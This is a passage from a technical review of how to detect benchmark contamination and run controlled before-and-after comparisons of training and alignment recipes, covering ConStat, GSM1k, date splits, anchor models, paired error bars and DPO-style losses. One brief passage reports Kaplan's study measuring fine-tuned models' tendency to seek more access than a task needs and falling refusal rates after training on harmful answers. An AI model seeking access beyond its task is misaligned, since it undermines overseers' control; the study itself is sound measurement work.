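Translating RepliQA, a set of questions about fictional subjects, into Chinese looks like an exception, with a fidelity of 0.962 and an increase in resistance under mild contamination from 0.709 to 0.966. But a clean model probably gets nearly all these questions wrong in any language, which would make fidelity high automatically. Resistance is also a limited measure because it counts every changed result, including those caused by the extra training in general and not by remembering the questions.

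### Letting models write the next version

*ArenaBencher* (Liu, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) automates the whole revision. GPT-4o describes the skill that each question tests, writes five candidate replacements, and checks that their answers are correct. Three models, drawn from a pool of six, then attempt the candidates. The system keeps the candidates that are hardest for these models and uses them as examples for the next round. After three rounds, the hardest surviving candidate replaces the original question.

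The tests became much harder. On GSM8K, the best model's accuracy fell from 90.1% to 58.6%. Human reviewers checked 100 new questions and judged that 95 tested the same skill as the originals and 96 were valid. One faulty question had lost information needed to solve it.

The rankings also changed. Mistral-7B rose from fifth to third of the six models on the maths test, and fell from second-safest to fourth on a set of harmful requests. We can't tell whether the new rankings are more accurate. Liu and colleagues did not deliberately contaminate any models, so they can't separate the effect of removing memorised questions from the effect of choosing harder ones.

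According to the paper's abstract, the method improves the separation between models, measured as the average distance of their accuracies from the mean. But in the default set-up, separation fell on all three benchmarks (on GSM8K, from 15.2 to 12.2). The method is also meant to improve fairness, meaning that failures are spread evenly across the models. The paper defines fairness as 100% minus separation, so a revision can improve one only by making the other worse.

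### Comparing scores across a revision

A revision breaks the record of past scores unless someone runs the same models on both versions. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) does this for eight models on a benchmark that asks whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's code. The new version has larger tasks and stricter grading. Results for four of the models were:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Change in points |
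|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |

No fixed adjustment would convert scores from one version to the other, since the drops range from 9 points to 26. SWE-2 also went from third place to sixth among the eight models. Its recipe may have fitted the old version unusually well, or the model may be weaker at the larger, more demanding tasks, but the two sets of scores aren't enough to tell which.

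Changing the test software can make new scores incomparable with old ones, even when the questions stay the same. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, an upgrade to its testing set-up in February 2026 raised scores significantly. Epoch AI retested key models and left the older results out of its default graph. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports a more extreme case on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with OpenAI's. A developer who changed the recipe and the harness together could mistake a 37-point gain from the harness for an effect of training.

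## Detecting drift by comparing scores on matched tests

When a model scores lower on a new version of a benchmark, the new version may just be harder. An auditor can check by running many models on both versions to see how the two scores usually relate. If a model scores much higher on the original than its score on the new version predicts, the excess is a sign of drift. The comparison needs only scores, so outsiders can make it without the training data or token probabilities that most leak detectors rely on.

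### ConStat

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, turned this idea into a statistical test. They define contamination by its effect, as inflated performance that doesn't generalise. A model that trained on leaked questions but gained nothing from them counts as clean, while one whose score rose only because its developers kept selecting on the benchmark counts as contaminated. ConStat therefore measures something close to target-only gain. It works as follows:

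1. Choose a set of reference models. The team used 20 from well-known developers, plus an imaginary model that guesses at random.
2. Choose a matched test, and run every model on both tests.
3. Sort the reference models' scores on each test separately. Pair the lowest score on one with the lowest on the other, the next lowest with the next lowest, and so on. Fit a smooth curve, *H*, through the pairs.
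4. Use the curve to convert the suspect model's score on the matched test into a predicted score on the target, and subtract the prediction from its actual score.
5. Repeat the calculation many times with randomly resampled models and questions, to see whether chance could explain the result.

In symbols, where *S* is the suspect model's score:

excess = *S*(target) − *H*(*S*(matched test))

In the paper's example, a model scores 60% on the matched test. The target test is harder, so the curve predicts a score of 37% on it, but the model scores 72%, an excess of 35 points. Subtracting the matched score from the target score would have shown a gap of only 12 points. When the target is the easier test, plain subtraction overstates the excess instead, and in simulations it flagged clean models far too often.

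The meaning of an excess depends on the matched test. Dekoninck and colleagues used three kinds:

- **Reworded questions.** GPT-4 Turbo rephrased each question. An excess means that the model depended on the original wording.
- **Synthetic questions.** GPT-4 Turbo wrote about 1,000 new questions in the style of each benchmark. An excess means that the model did better on the benchmark's own questions than on others like them.
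- **A different benchmark for the same skill**, such as MathQA for GSM8K. An excess means that some of the model's success was specific to one benchmark, possibly to its format.

To validate the method, the team deliberately trained models on half of each benchmark and used the other half to measure the true inflation. With synthetic questions, ConStat detected 60 of 61 contaminated models. The best rival detector found 71%, even with a threshold tuned on clean questions that a real auditor wouldn't have. Three versions of Llama 2 7B trained on GSM8K test questions show why the choice of matched test matters:

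| How the model trained on the questions | True inflation | Excess against reworded questions | Excess against synthetic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording, five passes | 79 points | 40 points | 83 points |
| Original wording, one pass | 8 points | 5 points | 12 points |
| Reworded, five passes | 50 points | −7 points | 56 points |

A developer who trains on paraphrases can therefore defeat a test made of paraphrases.

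In 2024, Dekoninck and colleagues used synthetic questions as the matched test and found that Mistral 7B scored 8 points higher than predicted on GSM8K, and Llama 3 70B scored 7 points higher than predicted on ARC. Three leading 7-billion-parameter models on a public leaderboard also exceeded their GSM8K predictions by 7 to 8 points. Dekoninck and colleagues suspected repeated selection, because the leaderboard had thousands of entries and people often made new ones by merging models and keeping the merges that scored best.

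ConStat measures inflation only relative to the reference models. If all of them were trained on the same kind of task, the curve already includes the benefit of that training, and a new model trained on it too shows no excess. The paper argues that relative scores are enough for choosing between models, which is true, but a whole generation of models can drift together without the test detecting it.

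### How much a reworded test misses

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, measured how much of a leak's effect on scores remains when the questions are reworded. They trained four small models on 100 GSM8K questions and held out another 100 as controls. Relative to the controls, accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. An auditor comparing the two versions would have seen only the 6-point difference. Such an audit misses an estimated 76% of the effect, with a wide interval of 50% to 113%. On ARC, where the rewritten questions kept the original answer options, a leak that raised scores by 49 points produced no visible gap between the versions.

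They also audited five open models on both benchmarks and found no sign of exposure. This is weak evidence that the models were not exposed, because their rule would have detected a planted ten-point advantage in only 5% of GSM8K audits and 11% of ARC audits.

The rule is insensitive partly because it allows for the chance that rewriting alone made the questions harder. To estimate that effect, Opoku and Banahene wrote control questions that had never been public and rewrote them in the same way. No model could have memorised the originals, so any systematic gap between the two versions must come from the rewriting. They had only 40 to 60 control questions per benchmark, too few for a precise estimate, but a check of this kind is necessary. They cite a 2026 reanalysis of ConStat's data by Xiao and Cheng, in which clean models scored about 21 points lower on HellaSwag solely because the questions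 had been paraphrased.

### Newly written twins

A matched test made of entirely new questions avoids the problem that memorised content can survive a paraphrase. The best-known example is GSM1k, which Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built to match GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Human writers saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed a set number of steps. Other people solved each new problem independently, and the team discarded any on which the answers disagreed. The team then dropped more problems until the sizes of the answers matched GSM8K's, leaving 1,205.

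The team used people and old models to check that the two tests matched. People asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five were right 22% of the time, barely better than chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k was no harder. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data is older than GSM8K, also did about equally well on both, but they solve so few of these problems that a difference would be hard to detect.

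The Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K at almost every model size, while the leading models of the time showed almost no drop. ConStat's results agree about Mistral but not about Phi-2, which lost 6% on GSM1k but did not score significantly higher on GSM8K than its results on synthetic questions would predict. Phi-2 may have done well on the synthetic questions because GPT-4 Turbo wrote them and Phi-2 was trained partly on machine-written text.

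A recent application comes from Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*. They reran MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. DeepSWE should be hard to leak, since Epoch AI describes its tasks as written from scratch for open-source projects and never added to them. (*Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* had described the code as private.)

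The drops may mean that models overfit to familiar tasks, as Qin and colleagues suggest, or simply that the altered tasks are harder. Both models' scores fell by similar amounts, which fits the second explanation, and the rerun included no model known to be free of tuning to familiar tasks. Running a dozen older models on both versions would help to separate the two explanations. Even a drop too large to be explained by difficulty would not show whether a model had trained on leaked tasks or on similar ones. To tell these apart, the team looks for models that reproduce test material word for word.

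### Splitting questions by date

An auditor can also make a matched pair from a single benchmark by splitting its questions at a model's training cutoff. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) did this with forecasting questions, whose outcomes a model may already have read. It measured error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. The models averaged 0.11 on questions from before their cutoffs and 0.24 on later ones.

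Two checks make this result more convincing. Human forecasters did almost equally well on both groups of questions, with scores of 0.232 and 0.243, so the later questions weren't much harder. The error also jumped at a different date for each model, September 2024 for GPT-5.1 and January 2025 for DeepSeek-V3.2, in line with their cutoffs. A change in the questions would have affected both models at the same time.

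Newer studies give less clear results. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a collection of human-written puzzles published in November, tested nine current models on puzzles posted up to 2020 and on puzzles posted after the cutoff. All nine did worse on the recent ones, by between 6 points (Claude Opus 5.5) and 24 points (Grok 4.7). But all nine were tested on the same 56 recent puzzles, so one hard batch could have lowered every score. Only the three largest drops exceeded twice their standard error, and *Puzzling-Bench* does not treat the result as a measurement of contamination.

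A date split can also miss exposure. *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026) found no significant difference between how well models ranked drug targets whose clinical trials began before the models' cutoffs and how well they ranked those whose trials began after. It notes that companies often announce a trial before it starts, so a model may know about a trial that began after its cutoff, and that developers' stated cutoffs are approximate. Recent questions can also be scarce. *ORQA* (2026), a benchmark of professional knowledge, had only three questions from after GPT-5.4's cutoff.

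### Public and hidden questions

Randomly splitting one pool of questions into public and private parts, much as *Excess Separability* proposed, avoids most differences in difficulty. *GIM* (2026) compared 47 model configurations on its public and private questions. The two sets of ability estimates correlated at about 0.97, and no model stood out as doing better on the public questions.

*NitiBench+* (2026), a Thai-law benchmark released in November, also has a public part, called the validation split, a hidden part and a third part kept in reserve. At release, 13 models' scores on the public and hidden parts differed by 0.05 points on average and 0.16 at most, on the benchmark's own scale. These small gaps are a baseline for judging later models. According to the paper, a new model whose public score is far ahead of its hidden score "has seen the validation split". That claim is too definite,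 because developers could produce the same gap without training on the public questions if they repeatedly used scores on them to choose between versions of a model.

Real exposure to benchmark questions can produce a large gap in scores. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) tested models on translated questions from XNLI, a language-understanding benchmark. Two models whose documentation reports training on XNLI's development questions scored 11 to 27 points lower on its test questions than on the development questions.

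If a test's public and hidden questions differ in difficulty, a leak can go unnoticed. On *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, models scored 3.8 points lower on the 30 public questions than on the 112 hidden ones. If the public questions leak into training data and raise a later model's score on them by 4 points, its two scores will be nearly equal. An auditor should therefore compare the gap between a new model's scores with the gap at release.

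### Keeping old models as anchors

A matched test can also reveal drift over time. The auditor keeps a private test unchanged, saves a group of older models as anchors, and uses them to fit the curve between the private test and the target benchmark. As models from new recipes arrive, the auditor checks whether they still fall on it:

*S*(target) = *H*(*S*(frozen test)) + *d* · *N* + noise

Here *N* is 1 for models from new recipes and 0 for the anchors, so *d* is how much higher the new models score on the target, on average, than anchors with the same frozen-test score. The regression resembles the one Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used to compare older and newer models, but it controls for a test score instead of compute. Suppose anchors that score 60% on the frozen test average about 65% on the target, while new models with the same frozen-test score average 74%. Then *d* is about 9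 points, and the relation between the tests has changed, even if scores on both are rising.

Rerunning the anchors also helps find faults in the test. A saved model stays the same, so if its score moves by more than noise, the questions, the judge or the software has changed. *Before Blaming the Model, Check Whether the Whole Task Moved*, by Fronset, a company that compares models for business tasks, gives an example from late 2026. Several models from different companies lost exactly 0.07 points on the same task, which Fronset took as a sign that something about the task had shifted.

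Anchors must be models the auditor can run again unchanged. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, recommends dating and keeping every run, and repeating the test when a provider changes the model behind its service. Very old models make poor anchors for hard tests because they score close to zero on all of them, so the group of anchors needs new members from time to time. A base model can also be a poor anchor if it has memorised the target test. Qin and colleagues found that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base could reproduce 96% of HumanEval's problems along with their reference solutions.

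It also helps to save each model's answer to each question. Stanford's AIMS Lab has published 67,000 results from 134 models and agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, along with a Rasch analysis, which estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task:

P(model solves task) = σ(ability − difficulty)

Here σ is the logistic function. An auditor could use older models to estimate each task's difficulty, then look for a new model that solves tasks far above its apparent level while failing easier ones. The hard tasks that such a model solves would be a good place to start looking for leaks.

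### False alarms

A harder twin doesn't lower every model's score equally. Suppose each task in the twin combines two independent tasks from the original. A model that solves 95% of the original tasks will solve about 90% of the twin's, and a model that solves 80% will solve 64%. The weaker model loses 16 points and the stronger one about 5, though neither original score was inflated. ConStat's curve can correct for this if the reference models cover the same range of ability.

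A difference in format can also create a gap between matched tests. With MathQA as the matched test, Phi-2 scored 36 points higher on GSM8K than predicted. GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, but the team's version of MathQA required an immediate multiple-choice answer, so Phi-2, a small model trained to reason in writing, couldn't do so. Changes in the test software can have a similar effect. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) notes that even an uncontaminated score can be impossible to interpret if nobody reports the test set-up.

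Score ceilings can distort the comparison in two ways. If the matched test is too easy, two models may both score 99% on it although one is much better, and the better model's higher score on a hard target then looks like inflation. A target that is too easy hides real inflation, because a model that would score 95% without a leak can gain at most 5 points from one. The tiny gaps between the leading models' scores on GSM8K and GSM1k are therefore only weak evidence that they hadn't trained on GSM8K.

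Stricter scoring is one way to separate models whose scores are all close to the maximum. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested models on simple questions in groups of four. The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts, but 80.5% to 92.4% on a measure that requires consistent success across a group. Models are also hard to tell apart on alignment tests when every model's rate of misconduct is close to zero.

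Real specialisation can make a model beat its predicted score. For example, a model trained on better medical texts should do so on a medical benchmark if the matched test covers science in general. A matched test within the speciality can show whether this is the explanation. InternLM2-Math 7B, a maths model, scored 39 points more on GSM8K than its MathQA score predicted, but not significantly more than its score on synthetic GSM8K questions predicted, so it was good at this kind of problem and not just at the published examples.

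### Which comparison detects what

A matched test can reveal a source of target-only gain only if that source raises the two scores by different amounts:

| Comparison | Leaked items | Training on the test task | Repeated selection | Grader shared with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded questions | Partly | No | Mostly no | No |
| New twin in the same format | Yes | Only if the practice copied quirks the twin lacks | Yes | No |
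| Different benchmark for the same skill | Yes | Yes, if the format differs | Yes | Yes, if the grader differs |
| Questions split by date | Yes, if the cutoff is accurate | No | Yes, if the newer questions played no part in selection | No |
| Public and hidden questions | Yes, if the hidden part stayed hidden | No | Yes, if developers never saw hidden scores | No |
| Same questions, different grader | No | No | No | Yes |

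Li and Xu made this last comparison when they scored the same methods with two judges. ConStat's curve would suit it well, since reference models could show how much stricter one judge is than the other.

Comparing scores with a different benchmark can detect all four sources, but it also produces the most false alarms and can't tell the sources apart. Combining comparisons narrows the possibilities. If a model shows an excess against a benchmark in another format but none against a new twin in the same format, leaked items and repeated selection are unlikely causes. The excess could still come from practice with the format, a shared grader or real specialisation. Changing only the grader would test whether the grader contributes.

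## How to run a controlled before-and-after comparison

Comparing two finished models doesn't isolate the effect of their training recipes. The models may have started from different checkpoints and trained on different data, and one team may have tried five settings while the other tried a hundred. The published scores may also come from different prompts or graders.

Scores can differ in this way even within one document. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the smaller of its two open models, with 8 billion parameters, scores 47.2 on AlpacaEval with a Llama judge and 42.7 with GPT-4.1 as the judge. On HumanEval, the same model scores 68.8 with one attempt per problem and 85.5 with ten. A reader who took a "before" score from one table and an "after" score from another could mistake a change of metric for an effect of training.

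### The protocol

To attribute a difference to the recipes, a team has to run both itself and keep everything else as equal as possible:

1. Before training, write down the target benchmark, the fresh test, the main comparison and how to analyse it.
2. Start both recipes from the same checkpoint, then repeat the comparison from at least one other checkpoint.
3. Give both recipes the same data, unless the comparison is about the data.
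4. Give both the same tuning budget, and choose their settings without looking at the fresh test.
5. Train each recipe several times with different random seeds.
6. Add a placebo arm, in which a copy of the checkpoint gets the same amount of training on material that shouldn't affect the behaviour of interest.
7. Run both tests on the starting checkpoint and on every finished model, with the same prompts, software and grader, and without the extra task training that train-before-test adds.

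The simplest comparison changes one thing at a time. *OpenDataArena* (2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, compares more than 120 post-training datasets across more than 600 training runs, keeping the base model, training settings and tests fixed. Any difference in results is therefore due to the data, but only at the chosen settings. The datasets range from a few thousand examples to over 100,000, so one learning rate is unlikely to suit them all.

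An experiment by Xu and colleagues shows how misleading shared settings can be. They tested online DPO, in which the model writes new answers during training and a judge scores them to form preference pairs. (Ordinary, offline DPO uses pairs made before training.) The settings that worked best on an 8-billion-parameter model cut a 70-billion-parameter model's coding score from 60.5 to 44.3. With a lower learning rate and a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, the score stayed at 60 or 61. A team that tried only the first settings would have concluded that online DPO damages coding.

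Equal tuning budgets are therefore fairer than identical settings, but teams rarely provide them. For the 8-billion-parameter model, Xu and colleagues tried 82 combinations of settings for offline DPO, all on the previous version of Apertus, but only three learning rates for online DPO on its own. A larger search is more likely to find good settings, and also more likely to produce a high score by chance.

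Using the same examples doesn't guarantee the same amount of training either. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned models on two versions of the same conversations, with and without written reasoning before each answer. Both text-only versions covered 3.48 million conversations twice. But the reasoning made the examples longer, so the model trained with it saw 10.2 billion tokens and the other saw 4.4 billion. A difference between the two models could come from the reasoning itself or from the extra training.

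Software faults can also look like effects of a recipe. The last training stage for the smaller Apertus model teaches it to follow a published charter of values. The team left this stage out of the 70-billion-parameter model because it seemed to harm the model's abilities, most visibly in maths. After the release, they traced the damage to tokenizer settings that didn't match those of the previous stage. Once they corrected the settings, the stage left most abilities unchanged.

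### An invented example

Suppose a team applies recipes A and B to the same checkpoint and gets these invented scores:

| | Target benchmark | Fresh test |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 50 | 45 |
| After recipe A | 64 | 47 |
| After recipe B | 58 | 52 |
| Gain from A | 14 | 2 |
| Gain from B | 8 | 7 |

A leads by 6 points on the target benchmark but trails by 5 on the fresh test. To estimate each recipe's target-only gain, the team can use a calculation that economists call difference-in-differences:

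target-only gain = (target after − target before) − (fresh after − fresh before)

This gives 14 − 2 = 12 points for A and 8 − 7 = 1 point for B. If the team wants the ability and not just the benchmark score, B is the better recipe.

The two target-only gains differ by 11 points. Because both recipes started from the same scores, the team could have calculated this difference from the finished models alone, by adding A's lead on the target to its deficit on the fresh test. But the team needs the starting scores to know whether either recipe helped. If the checkpoint had scored 55 on the fresh test, both recipes would have made the model worse at it.

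The formula assumes that real ability raises both scores equally. If an improvement worth one point on the target benchmark were worth only half a point on the fresh test, A's 2-point gain on the fresh test would predict a 4-point gain on the target. That would leave a target-only gain of 10 points. B's 7-point gain would predict 14 points, which is 6 more than it gained on the target. If the fresh test were instead twice as responsive as the target, the target-only gains would be 13 points for A and 4.5 for B. A looks more closely fitted to the target in every case, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how the two scores are assumed to relate. A curve fitted to older models' scores on both tests, like ConStat's, can provide a better conversion.

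When the two sets of tests measure different things, the target-only gain can include improvements that aren't overfitting. For example, between supervised fine-tuning and release, the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model's average rose by 7.7 points on 37 development benchmarks and by 3.5 points on six held-out ones, which the team never used to select checkpoints. The formula gives a target-only gain of 4.2 points, but much of this probably isn't overfitting, because the development set includes tests of chat, tool use, toxicity and agreement with the Apertus charter, and the held-out set has nothing comparable. Four of those tests (AlpacaEval, BFCL, ToxiGen and the charter test) account for about 2.7 points of the rise in the development average.

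### How much of the gap could be noise

Suppose the fresh test in the invented example has 500 questions, so B answers 260 correctly and A answers 235. The team could calculate an error for each score and combine the two, but this ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference on each question instead. For right-or-wrong answers, this requires only two counts: *b*, the questions that only B gets right, and *c*, the questions that only A gets right. With *n* questions in total:

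*d* = (*b* − *c*)/*n*

SE = √(((*b* + *c*)/*n* − *d*²)/*n*)

Here *d* is the gap between the models and SE is its standard error. If *b* is 60 and *c* is 35, the gap is 5 points and its standard error is 1.9. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 9 points, so B's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Without pairing, the standard error would be about 3.2 points and the interval would include zero. Pairing helps because the models tend to get the same questions wrong, and it helps most when they share a starting checkpoint.

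The difference between the target-only gains has a larger standard error because it uses two tests. If the gap between A and B on the target benchmark also has a standard error of 1.9, the combined standard error is √(1.9² + 1.9²), or 2.7 points. The 11-point difference is about four times as large. For planning, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses the smallest change that a study would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. In this example that is nearly 8 points. Halving the smallest detectable change would take four times as many questions, or 2,000 on each test.

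The team can reduce the error further by asking each question several times and averaging the scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates that when two models each answer HumanEval's 164 problems once, an unpaired analysis needs a gap of about 11 points for statistical significance. With pairing and enough averaging, a gap of 2 to 4 points can be enough.

Wang also compared two training runs from the same checkpoint on SWE-bench Verified. An unpaired analysis found no clear difference between them. With pairing, the gap was 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Averaging each run's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the gap to 3.5 standard errors.

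The benefit of averaging is limited. In Miller's example, where questions vary evenly in difficulty, asking each one twice cuts the variance of a model's score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. No amount of repetition can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

None of these calculations covers differences between training runs. If a recipe's score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the gap between single runs of two such recipes has a standard deviation of 2.8 points from seed variation alone. With three runs of each recipe, the standard deviation of the gap between their averages falls to 1.6. The spread between seeds can't replace the error calculated from the questions, because every run is scored on the same questions. Wang found that seeds produced more statistically significant differences than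 chance would predict on one benchmark, and fewer on another. A careful comparison therefore reports both kinds of uncertainty.

### Several judgments of the same answer

The formulas above also assume that each question provides independent evidence. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error of an Anthropic model's score. The same problem arises when several people judge the same pair of answers, as they often do in studies of alignment.

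A study from September 2026 shows how much this can matter. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, wanted a model to follow a framework based on Islamic ethics and law. They trained three models from the same 4-billion-parameter checkpoint with the same pipeline of supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO:

- The baseline used only the pipeline's ordinary data.
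- The "SFT-Only" model also trained on about 2,800 expert-curated example answers.
- The "SFT+DPO" model trained on those examples and on 5,400 expert-curated preference pairs.

Despite their labels, all three models went through DPO, so comparing the last two shows what the curated pairs added but not whether DPO is better than SFT.

Three experts compared the models' answers to 150 new prompts without knowing which model had written which answer. They preferred SFT+DPO in 126 of the 450 judgments (28.0%) and SFT-Only in 94 (20.9%), and rated the rest as ties or joint failures. The three judgments on each prompt aren't independent, because they compare the same two answers. Sencar and colleagues took a majority vote on each prompt before testing, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.166). Treating all 220 preferences as independent would have given a one-sided p-value of about 0.02,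 and DPO would have seemed to help.

A majority vote is a cautious remedy because it discards information. The experts gave three different verdicts on a quarter of the prompts, and the test left those prompts out. The experts' agreement on this comparison was barely better than chance, which suggests their judgments were only weakly dependent, so some of the rise in the p-value probably came from the lost data. Averaging the three verdicts on each prompt and calculating the error from the 150 averages would account for dependence and keep every judgment.

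The result leaves the value of the curated pairs uncertain. They made up less than 3% of the preference data, so even a useful set might have had a small effect. The study also trained only one model per version of the recipe, so it can't show how much the result would vary across training seeds.

### Repeating the comparison from other checkpoints

A recipe can do well because it suits one particular starting point. Xu and colleagues applied four versions of DPO to the same fine-tuned checkpoint, and the average scores rose by:

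| Version of DPO | Gain on development benchmarks | Gain on held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Online | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Offline, then online | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Offline and online mixed | 4.1 | 4.5 |

The mixed version scored highest on both sets of benchmarks, so its lead doesn't look like overfitting to the development set. But when the team repeated the comparison on the four checkpoints prepared for the final model, online DPO alone did as well as the mixture, and the team chose it because it was simpler. Held-out tests can't prevent the mistake of assuming that a lead on one checkpoint will hold on others, since the earlier lead may have been real for that checkpoint or due to chance variation in training.

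The team warns that scores from these experiments are "comparable only within a table", because the checkpoints, test suites and some of the judges changed between experiments. Online DPO's AlpacaEval score, for example, is 38.6 in this comparison and 32.7 in the results for the final model. The lower score comes from a different starting checkpoint and a different judge, so the drop doesn't show that the recipe got worse. For a fair comparison, the team would have to run both checkpoints through the same version of the test.

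### Why a placebo arm helps

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour even when the training data is unrelated to that behaviour. To measure this, Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions with subtly harmful answers and compared it with a placebo copy trained on correct answers to the same questions.

The original model refused 87% of a set of harmful requests, the placebo copy 79%, and the copy trained on harmful answers 62%. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the whole 25-point fall would seem to come from the harmful answers. Measured against the placebo, their effect is about 16 points. The placebo copy's fall was within the margin of error, as the test had only 35 requests. But the placebo fall was 31 points when the model answered without reasoning first, and 19 points for a Llama model. Kaplan treats these larger figures as exploratory because he hadn't planned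 the comparison in advance.

A suitable placebo for an alignment recipe depends on what the recipe is meant to teach. If the recipe is meant to make a model more honest, the placebo could be the same number of training steps on answers of similar length and quality that don't involve honesty. If honesty scores rise as much with the placebo as with the recipe, the recipe's honesty content probably didn't cause the increase.

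Sencar and colleagues' baseline only partly serves this purpose. The SFT-Only model beat it by 51.3% to 14.4%, but its answers averaged 340 words, compared with 152 for the baseline, and longer answers were more likely to win. Some of the extra length was intended, because the framework calls for fuller explanations. A fourth model, trained on equally long and careful answers about unrelated subjects, would have helped separate the effect of the framework from that of length.

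### Checking the measurement itself

It helps to check first that the method finds no change when nothing has changed. Kaplan asked each of 40 model versions every question twice and compared the two sets of answers. On questions about self-interest, such as whether a model would take more access than its task needs, the two sets typically differed by about 3 points. The difference was statistically significant for two of the 40 versions, the number expected by chance. Running the same unmodified model on different rented servers also moved its score by up to 3 points, so an effect of that size would mean little if the "before" and "after" tests ran on different machines.

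A grader's constant bias largely cancels out when the same grader marks both sets of answers, but not if a recipe has taught the model to exploit that bias. The fresh test for an alignment recipe should therefore use a grader that was not used in training, ideally from a different model family.

Test settings can also hide a large change. Kaplan trained a series of models on different mixtures of correct and harmful medical answers. When three-quarters of the answers were harmful, the model's score on self-interest was only 1.2 points below the placebo's if it reasoned before answering, but 30.4 points below with reasoning switched off. A developer who tested only with reasoning on would have missed nearly all of the change. Some users switch reasoning off to save time and money, so both recipes need testing in every mode people are likely to use.

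Score ceilings can also hide changes. A second judge scored the placebo model's answers from 1 to 7 and gave 97% of them a 7. It therefore helps to report how large an effect the test could have missed. With reasoning on, Kaplan could rule out a change of more than about 3 points in self-interest for the model trained on three-quarters harmful answers. That bound is more informative than "no significant difference", but it applies only to the mode he tested.

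Kaplan's study also shows why it helps to fix the main comparison in advance. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score did not change, but self-interest fell by about 18 points. Because of that large fall, he tested self-interest again with new questions and found a drop of 12 points. Some shrinkage is normal after picking the largest of several noisy results. The effect would have looked about 50% larger if he had reported only the first run, and he would have missed it if he had planned to report only the overall average.

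## What controlled comparisons of alignment recipes have found

Few published comparisons meet every condition of that protocol. Two large studies of preference optimisation come close to meeting several of them. Each trained many copies of the same models with the same data and software, and changed mainly the loss, the quantity that training reduces. Researchers have proposed dozens of losses as improvements on DPO, often based on gains of a few points on AlpacaEval 2 or Arena-Hard.

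### The DPO and SimPO losses

DPO and SimPO both learn from a prompt *x* with a preferred answer *y*₁ and a rejected answer *y*₂:

DPO loss = −log σ( *β* · [ log( π(*y*₁|*x*) / π₀(*y*₁|*x*) ) − log( π(*y*₂|*x*) / π₀(*y*₂|*x*) ) ] )

SimPO loss = −log σ( *β* · log π(*y*₁|*x*) / |*y*₁| − *β* · log π(*y*₂|*x*) / |*y*₂| − *γ* )

- π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer *y*.
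- π₀(*y*|*x*) is the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting checkpoint.
- |*y*| is the length of the answer in tokens.
- *β* sets how strongly the loss responds to a given difference between the answers.
- *γ* is a target margin, the lead that SimPO sets for the preferred answer.
- σ is the logistic function.

When DPO training begins, the model and its reference are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose *β* is 0.1, and training makes the preferred answer 20 times as likely as before and the rejected one half as likely. The bracket is then log 20 − log 0.5, or 3.7, and the loss falls to 0.53.

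SimPO changes DPO's loss by dropping the reference model, averaging the answer's log-probability over its length and adding a margin. IPO keeps DPO's difference in log-ratios but replaces −log σ with a squared penalty. ORPO replaces the ratio to the reference model with the odds of the answer, *p*/(1 − *p*).

All four of these losses are pairwise, meaning that they depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores. A pointwise loss has a separate term for each answer. In ASFT, for example, with scores *s*₁ and *s*₂:

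ASFT loss = −log σ(*β* · *s*₁) − log σ(−*β* · *s*₂)

If *β* is 1 and the scores are 3 and 2, this loss is 2.18. Lowering both scores by 2.5 reduces it to 0.95, even though the preferred answer is still one point ahead. A pairwise loss would stay the same.

### Eight losses after tuning

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) compared four pairwise and four pointwise losses in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. In the main experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 208,000 UltraChat conversations, then applied each loss to preference pairs from UltraFeedback.

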